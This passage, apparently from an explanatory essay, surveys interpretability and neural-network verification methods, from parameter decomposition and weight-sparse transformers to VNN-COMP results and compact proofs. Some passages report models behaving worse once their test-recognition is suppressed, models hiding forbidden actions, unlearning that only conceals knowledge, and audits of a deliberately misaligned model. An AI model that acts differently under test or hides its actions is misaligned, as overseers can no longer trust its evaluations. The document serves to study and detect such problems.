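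Anthropic introduced this method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). When its researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with transcoders, the most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time. The graph for a single prompt matches the original more closely only because it includes error nodes, which restore what the transcoders lost and which nobody has explained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add that the method does not fully explain why attention heads attend to the positions they do. The weights between features are also so noisy that researchers need a new graph for each prompt.

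Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection: nobody can calculate the network's output from an attribution graph alone, because the graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the rule that connects them. The strengths can also mislead. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and one scores 5 higher than the other, so it receives 99.3% of the attention. Removing the whole difference would lower that token's share to 50%, but an estimate based on the slope at the starting point, which is close to zero, would put the drop at only about 3 percentage points.

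Better features would not remove all of this noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features interfere with one another because they share a limited number of activations. In the two-neuron example, a component that reads the cat direction receives −1 whenever a dog is present at strength 2, although the network may have no use for that connection. Anthropic's researchers found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. It is reasonable to ignore these connections when describing ordinary behaviour, but a guarantee also has to cover unusual inputs, and one of those might activate both features at once.

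### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. A layer's weights form a matrix $W$, which converts one list of activations into another, and the method writes the matrix as a sum of pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. For example, a matrix that converts yards to feet and feet to inches is the sum of a piece that multiplies yards by 3 and a piece that multiplies feet by 12. If an input contains only yards, deleting the second piece does not change the output, so an explanation of that output needs only the first.

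In a real network nobody knows the pieces in advance, and many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two earlier ways of choosing among them. The first split the whole network into large components and kept only those with the most influence on each example. The second used pieces with one direction in and one out, and trained another network to predict which pieces matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, built on the second method. During training, they switch off the pieces predicted to be unimportant, fully or partly, both in random combinations and in combinations found by searching for those that do the most damage. They penalise any resulting change in the network's output, and add further penalties to keep the number of important pieces small.

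The strict test rules out fake explanations that are only lookup tables. Someone could invent a separate component for each training example, chosen so that it alone gives the right output for that example. Every output would match and each example would need only one component, but the components would have no connection to how the network works. This explanation fails the test because switching on other examples' components, which are supposed to be irrelevant, changes the output.

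They applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The loss in the table is a standard measure of prediction error. "Compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original network needed to do equally well.

| What remains switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
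| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the small remainder they fail to capture | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

In the last row, the probability that the network typically assigns to the correct next token is about a fifth lower than in the original. This is respectable for an explanation that uses 2% of the pieces in every layer at once. It compares well with the 10% for a single layer of GPT-4, though the models differ too much for a close comparison.

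The result is much worse when a search looks for damaging combinations of unimportant pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues ran such a search and measured how far the predictions moved from the original network's, with 0 meaning no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, when the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. They argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, since a search can exploit faint interference that would never matter in practice, but they think their decomposition should be more robust than it is. At present, "unimportant" means unimportant in most combinations, which is not enough to support a sound bound.

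A good explanation should also let people change a network on purpose. The group found a piece of the network that handles emoticons and edited its output by hand, so that the model tended to continue an emoticon with the letter "o". The edit had some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on only 10 examples had more across the whole dataset. The group says it cherry-picked the task because few pieces seemed to be involved.

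### Networks trained to be readable

Because finished networks are so hard to interpret, developers could train ones that are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

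The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, where the network typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 86%. They removed a part by fixing it at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

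The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Removing the circuit badly damages the model's performance on the task. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. This task uses 9 of them, and the others may matter on other inputs.

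The researchers used another circuit to find faults they had not seen in tests. The circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging the detector's output over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, and one gives 0.125. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues gave the model long nested lists, and it did fail to close them properly. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability too. This is probably the clearest case in which someone read a language model's algorithm and correctly predicted a failure on inputs unlike the tested ones.

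Researchers can interpret more of a weight-sparse transformer than a few hand-picked circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports separate explanations for a substantial fraction of the surviving weights, far more than in ordinary networks.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but they doubt that such models will ever be efficient enough to compete with the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even small models used neurons with several meanings for the more complex tasks. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they had picked ones that seemed simple.

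One way to avoid this drawback is to use a sparse model to help interpret an ordinary one. The researchers trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quote-type value in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task. They suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

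Another design builds concepts chosen by people into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the network predicts the concepts, and the second part makes its decision from those predictions alone. A bird classifier, for instance, first predicts wing colour and beak shape, and then the species. Their models were competitive with ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading knee X-rays. The main drawbacks are that people have to provide labels for every concept and that the second part can't use any information the concepts leave out.

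For the cart, the concepts might be the presence of a person and the distance to them. Anyone could then read the rule that turns those two values into a braking command. But a trained network still produces the values from camera images, and it may mistake a mannequin for a person or overlook someone carrying a mattress. The values can also encode information that their names don't indicate. If the network may output any number between 0 and 1 for "person present", training can lead it to use 0.91 for adults and 0.94 for children, and the second part can learn to treat them differently. Forcing each answer to be exactly yes or no prevents this but usually reduces accuracy.

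Developers can tie the internal variables of a learned world model to physical quantities in the same way. In a model of the water tank that works from camera images, they could train one variable to match gauge readings and then update it with the known equation, so that the network learns only how images relate to levels. Engineers could then compare the variable with a measurement and inspect the prediction step. The link between images and levels would remain uninterpreted, and the cart's hardest problem also lies in relating images to physical quantities.

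### Full explanation of very small networks

Most of these methods explain part of a large network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead started with small networks in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few neurons at each step.

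Because people disagree about what counts as an explanation, ARC uses a numerical test. A good explanation of a network should let someone calculate its accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as they could estimate it by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 2 neurons and 10 weights, and it compares two numbers. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, so the inputs divide into a few regions, and in each region the output is a weighted difference of the two numbers. ARC checked each region. In most of them, the network is always right. In two regions, the weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only when the numbers are nearly equal. From this, ARC used a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to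 the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

The explanation of this network is good enough to support a proof because it identifies where every error lies. But checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible for larger networks. A network with 16 neurons that reads 10 numbers has up to $2^{160}$ combinations of neurons being on or off. For a 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and it believes it more or less understands the result.

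The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and it is right 95.3% of the time on sequences of ten numbers. ARC understands some of it very well. After a rescaling, two of its neurons follow approximately these rules when the next number $x$ arrives:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + q, \qquad q_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; x - p - q)$$

For the sequence 3, 1, 5, the pair $(p, q)$ goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The sum $p + q$ is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. This invariant is like the one in insertion sort, and ARC could recover it from the weights and prove it with the same kind of argument.

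ARC explained three more neurons in similar terms. Most of the remaining 11 have dense connections, and the approximations in the explanation produce larger errors for more complicated neurons. ARC has not been able to use its partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random testing does. It says that doing so would be a major breakthrough, and has set this as a public challenge.

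However, ARC used what it had learned to build a network by hand for the same task. It has 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time, which is better than the trained network that nobody fully understands. The handmade version of the 32-weight network is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one. People can therefore learn enough from a network to build a better one well before they can fully explain the original, at least for tasks with a short exact definition, which nobody has for a concept like "person".

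It is hard to say how far findings from a 432-weight network apply to models with billions of weights. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC considers understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones. But a tiny network has no spare weights and may pack its algorithm unusually tightly. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a sparse model without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. Larger networks may therefore be easier to interpret per weight, but they have far more weights.

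### The dispute over ambition

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", which set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. A few weeks later Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" that this kind of reliability was out of reach, partly because SAEs and similar tools leave errors, and a deceptive thought could be in the part they fail to reconstruct. Nanda still thinks interpretability can add one imperfect layer to a set of defences, and he considers behavioural tests unreliable as well.

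DeepMind's team then moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, measuring progress by experiments on current models (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic's researchers had suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, and in some cases it then behaved moderately worse. They learned, without having to understand the whole model, that its good test results partly depended on recognising tests.

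A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks and now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time.

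Both leading teams have thus set aside full understanding as their main goal, though work on it continues at ARC and Goodfire and, on a smaller scale, at Anthropic. This does not mean that Amodei has abandoned the 2027 target, which requires only a detector that catches most problems. The new priorities may serve that target better than the old ones, but the detector is not ready. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of Lindsey's post, Anthropic considers its monitoring of internal activations too unreliable to be a main defence, although it can catch some problems that other monitoring misses.

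The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, illustrates what interpretability contributes in practice. Anthropic compared the model's SAE features on contrasting prompts to isolate those relevant to safety. It also used a newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. The activation is harder to rebuild if the description omits something important, so training tends to make the descriptions more informative.

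During the audit, the tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested but did not say so. It can therefore catch some of the cases that testers miss when they count only those in which a model mentions being tested. The researchers had to confirm their case studies with other methods because nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true or readable. The first copy could omit a fact, or describe it misleadingly, as long as the second copy could still rebuild the activation. Both copies are also trained networks that nobody has interpreted.

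Examining single neurons can reveal faults in a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how. If a model's knowledge is only hidden, a safety claim based on its failure to answer test questions would be wrong. Examining the model's internals can reveal this without having to find the question that brings the knowledge back. The neurons usually did worse as general detectors of harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

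Interpretability therefore already meets the standard of finding faults, including in models that people use. To reach Amodei's target, auditors would also have to know what share of a model's faults they find. They can estimate this by planting faults, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when they gave AI auditors a deliberately misaligned model to investigate. Auditors with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. But, as with the probes for deceptive responses, a detection rate measured on planted faults may not hold for faults that arise by accident or that a model has learned to hide.

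Researchers can replace a network with something readable for narrow tasks such as closing brackets or finding the second-largest number, but a programmer could often have written the replacement without studying a network. Researchers are further from being able to bound a network's error over all relevant inputs. ARC's explanation of a 10-weight network is good enough to give such a bound, but its explanation of a 432-weight network is not.

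## Proving properties of a trained network without interpreting it

Verification tools can use a large network's weights to bound its outputs, without anyone knowing what its neurons represent. A short calculation did the same for the yards network. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool then tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition, or to find an input that doesn't.

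### Bounding a two-neuron network

Suppose a small network limits the inflow to the water tank. It takes a requested inflow $x$ between 0 and 2 and calculates the allowed inflow $y$ from two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

Interval bound propagation carries the range of possible inputs through the network one operation at a time. Since $x$ is between 0 and 2, so is $h_1$. The value of $x-1$ is between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ is between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound, but the upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the claim. That bound combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, although $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x$ is 2, and $h_2$ is then 1.

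Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the range and bounding each part separately:

| Requested inflow | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on $y$ | Is $y$ at most 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Proved |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Undecided, so split again |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Proved |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Proved |

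The three proved parts cover every input from 0 to 2, so the claim holds for that whole range. To prove the stricter claim that $y$ is at most 1.01, the tool would need about 100 parts. The number of input variables matters even more, because splitting each variable's range in half gives 32 parts for five variables and $2^{3072}$ for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

For images, tools therefore usually split on neurons, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. If the second neuron is off, $x$ is at most 1 and $y$ equals $x$. If it is on, $y = x - (x-1) = 1$. Together, these cases prove that $y$ never exceeds 1, which no number of interval splits could prove.

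Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. The tool α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron with straight lines, which preserve its connection to the input. For any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, $h_2$ is at least $\alpha(x-1)$, so

$$y \le x - \alpha(x-1)$$

Over the whole range, this gives an upper bound of 2 if $\alpha = 0$ and exactly 1 if $\alpha = 1$, without any splitting. The tool searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the direction reversed. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search finds a poor slope, the bound is looser but still valid.

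### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track on a cloud machine with one graphics processor. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives some of its results.

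| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice, over ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 violated |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid in every state of a bounded region | 6 proved, 6 violated |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 proved, 6 violated, 1 undecided |
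| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 proved, 77 undecided |

Tools for verifying the aircraft networks have become much faster. The original verification took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, many of them in about two seconds. On VGG-16, it completed 15 proofs in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in 17 to 18 minutes each.

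The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG-16, and their designers had already simplified them, but α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 problems within 100 seconds each. Attention involves more complicated operations than ReLU, and straight lines fit those operations less well. The share of unsettled problems is also higher because α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the problems, left out those that a basic method could easily prove. Still, language models are transformers with billions of weights, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to verify one directly.

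Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are usually less accurate. One network in the competition classified 57% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, while good ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. For 35% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's answer stays correct if every pixel value changes by up to 8/255.

The tools can also be wrong. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one incorrect result and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, for 94, a count that includes invalid or missing counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that benchmark leaves out nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so it might not expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and two machines can get slightly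 different outputs from the same network. A proof with a very thin margin may therefore fail for the network that people run.

The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that another program can check, so that users don't have to trust the tool's code. This is becoming more important as AI systems write such code. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems and received no penalties.

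### What the proofs leave out

Most of the image proofs cover small changes to one picture, so each new picture needs a new proof. In the indoor-robot problems, the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The warehouse cart moves that far in 5 microseconds at full speed. The proof also assumes that the original picture is labelled correctly. If the cart's network fails to detect a person in one frame, a tool might prove that it also fails to detect them in every nearly identical frame.

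Proofs can cover a whole operating range when the network has few inputs. The safety certificates in the table are networks that mark out a set of safe states for a controlled system. The tool proves that every state in the set obeys the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the set. This is an invariant, like the water level in the tank, and the proof covers every state in the chosen region. The proof also needs equations for how the system moves, so it already depends on a world model.

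One language benchmark uses small networks that recognise certain kinds of message, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate trained network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, took the smallest box containing the resulting points, and asked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that it does for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a rewording the researchers did not try may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the network that produces the 30 numbers.

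"The model does not manipulate people" is much harder to verify. A verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, usually written as inequalities. But the same sentence can be honest advice to one person and manipulation of another, depending on what the listener knows and what the speaker is trying to achieve. Nobody has written a condition on a model's output numbers that separates the two, so this property cannot yet be given to a verifier.

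### The worst case

Verification can be very slow even when the property is stated precisely. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every such network would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, which researchers have sought for decades without success.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each variable is true (1) or false (0), and every clause in a list has to hold. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" fails only if $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1. A neuron that calculates $\max(0,\; c-a-b)$ outputs 1 then and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such neuron per clause, along with neurons that rule out values between 0 and 1, gives a network whose output can reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that can decide whether the output ever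 reaches 0 can therefore decide whether the puzzle has a solution. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), verification remains hard in this sense even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The result concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a tool that always reaches an answer may need exponential time, while one that relies on quick, approximate bounds will sometimes fail to reach one.

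Networks with few inputs are much easier to verify. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the $2^{100}$ possible on-off combinations of a hundred neurons. The network is linear in each region, so a standard method can check the regions one by one. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) used this idea in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* to show that verification time for two kinds of network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else stays fixed.

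Researchers had also argued that nobody could do much better than checking every region. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) used the same assumption to rule out certain fast approximations of a network's robustness. The hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted it.

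These lower bounds are therefore unsupported, though some may still be true. The NP-completeness result still stands because it does not rely on the hypothesis, and so do the other hardness results that Froese and colleagues proved without it. The refutation also does not make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just runs an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

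### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can verify an AI system. The theorem is that no single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, since no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop.

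The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the repaired TimSort. A fixed ReLU network is also far simpler than an arbitrary program, because it performs the same finite list of operations on every input and then stops. It has a finite number of linear regions, so checking them all would eventually settle any question expressed as linear inequalities. For a large network this might take longer than the age of the universe, but better methods can reduce the time needed.

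The difficulty of verification depends on the network's design. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verification takes polynomial time for some restricted ReLU networks, but that no algorithm can decide it for certain networks that operate on graphs. A language model that runs indefinitely with unlimited external memory is closer to an arbitrary program. Limiting its memory and number of steps makes the verification problem finite, but still far too large for current tools.

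### Learned world models with a bound on their error

In some VNN-COMP problems, the verifier must determine whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The simulation uses a small network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, but its proofs are about the approximation. Applying them to the drone requires a bound on how far the network's predictions can differ from the drone's motion.

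*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gathers work on learned world models that come with a bound on how far they depart from the original environment. An agent learns a simplified version of its environment, in which one state stands for many similar situations. A verifier can explore the simplified version, and researchers can estimate the gap between it and the original by sampling from the environment or a simulator, without equations for how the environment works.

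A simple bound shows how this helps. At each step, compare the model's probabilities for the next simplified state with the true ones. The error of that step is the most by which the two disagree about the probability of any outcome. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error over the steps the policy takes. Then the probabilities of a collision within $n$ steps satisfy

$$|P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{model}}| \le n\varepsilon$$

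This is because we can replace the model's prediction with reality one step at a time, and each replacement changes the probability of a collision by at most the error of that step. If the verifier shows that the probability in the model is at most 0.1% over 1,000 steps, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, the real probability is at most 1.1%.

The bound does not require anyone to interpret the network that produces the simplified states, but it does require several assumptions. The policy must choose its actions from the simplified state, because otherwise it could react to details the verifier did not cover. The simplification must keep collisions separate from near misses, so someone has to check what at least one of its labels refers to. The environment must stay the same, and $\varepsilon$ must be estimated from the situations the policy will meet.

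The last assumption often fails when an agent keeps learning. Delgrange describes a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there. Suppose the model's error is 0.2 in the shortcut and zero elsewhere. If the old policy spends one step in 10,000 there, $\varepsilon$ is 0.00002, which adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk over 1,000 steps. If a new policy spends a tenth of its steps there, $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.02 and $n\varepsilon$ to 20, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

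According to Delgrange, current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored every state. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates as the agent learns, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of world models that fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it is provably an improvement in all of them. If one of those models has forklifts in the shortcut, the robot stays in the corridor. The method has worked in small settings with finitely many states, but it needs a lot of data, and nobody has yet turned its extension to deep networks into a practical algorithm that plans with the learned model.

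## Turning an interpretation into a proof or a program

A tool such as α,β-CROWN splits a verification problem into cases without information about which differences between inputs affect the network's output. Someone who has worked out the network's algorithm can instead group the inputs it processes in the same way and check each group once. This can give a compact proof, which takes much less computation to check than running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) introduced the idea and tried it on networks that pick the largest of four numbers.

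### The largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layer, and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences. A computer can try every sequence in a minute or so, which let the researchers compare each proof with the true accuracy.

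The networks all learned nearly the same algorithm. The head attends more to larger numbers, and it copies whatever it attends to into the scores for the 64 possible answers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the sequence 12, 50, 52, 7, the head gives 92% of its attention to 52 and nearly all the rest to 50, so 52 easily gets the highest score. The hardest sequences contain several numbers just below the largest. For 51, 51, 52, 51, the 52 gets only 53% of the attention. Its score is then about 1.5 higher than that of 51, compared with about 22 higher if it got all the attention.

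Other parts of the network matter much less. The last number in the sequence also affects the scores through a direct path that bypasses the head, typically by around 2.5. The order of the numbers affects attention so little that removing this effect left the accuracy essentially unchanged. The head copies numbers below about 7 unreliably, but this can cause an error only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

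### How the interpretation shortens the proof

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the model's weights and a written argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong interpretation can therefore make the number uselessly low, but it can't produce a false guarantee. The researchers measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs.

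The simplest program uses no interpretation and runs the network on every sequence. This takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows 64-fold with each extra number in the sequence. If this check took one minute, the same check on sequences of ten numbers would take more than 100,000 years.

A much shorter proof works because the head averages the numbers it attends to. In the sequence 30, 10, 50, 20, both the 30 and the 10 distract from the 50. With averaging, the two together can do no more harm than two 30s or two 10s, whichever is worse. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one distractor. It also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because the network barely uses the order. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of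 possible values, which is 64, so the researchers call this the cubic proof. Sequences of ten numbers would need only about six times as many operations as sequences of four.

To run in less than cubic time, the program has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, which requires more detailed knowledge of the network. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention whatever the last number is, so the program can treat each of them as if it were the most harmful one. It also assumes the most harmful direct path instead of calculating the path for each last number. As a result, the proof can fail to count sequences that the network gets right. In 51, 51, 52, 51, for example, the correct answer leads by only 1.5, and a direct path that might shift the scores by 2.5 could reverse this, so the proof probably can't count the sequence as correct.

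The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives the average results for five of them.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ (2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified to its main pattern | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ (4 million) |
| The same, without multiplying out the matrices behind the attention scores | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ (2 million) |

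The cubic proof is a very good trade because it gives up less than 5 percentage points compared with brute force and needs about a four-millionth of the work. The sub-cubic proof cuts the work by another factor of 16 but gives up 25 points.

Part of the skill is assuming the worst case as rarely as possible. Suppose a total has two parts, and both depend on a number $y$. The first part is 0 when $y$ is 1 and 10 when $y$ is 2. The second is within 1 of 10 when $y$ is 1, and within 1 of 0 when $y$ is 2. The total is always at least 9, but adding the separate minimums gives −1, because they occur at different values of $y$. If the program first moves the second part's average at each $y$ into the first part, the first part is always 10, what remains is at least −1, and the bound is 9. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%. The trick works because some parts of the network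 barely vary with one of their inputs. Someone had to discover this by interpreting the network.

Even the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences undecided, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Daniel Filan, interviewing Gross for the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025, *40*), pointed out that an average is also the wrong measure if a rare failure would be a disaster. Gross replied that these proofs work case by case, so the same strategy can give more weight to the dangerous cases or require no failures at all. The bounds may then be much worse, though.

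### Structureless noise

The bounds weaken because the interpretation leaves out part of what the network computes. A network computes its 64 × 64 table of attention scores by multiplying four matrices. One pattern in the table, in which attention rises with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks mostly random, and Gross thinks deleting it would slightly improve the networks. But it is not zero, so a proof has to show that it does no harm.

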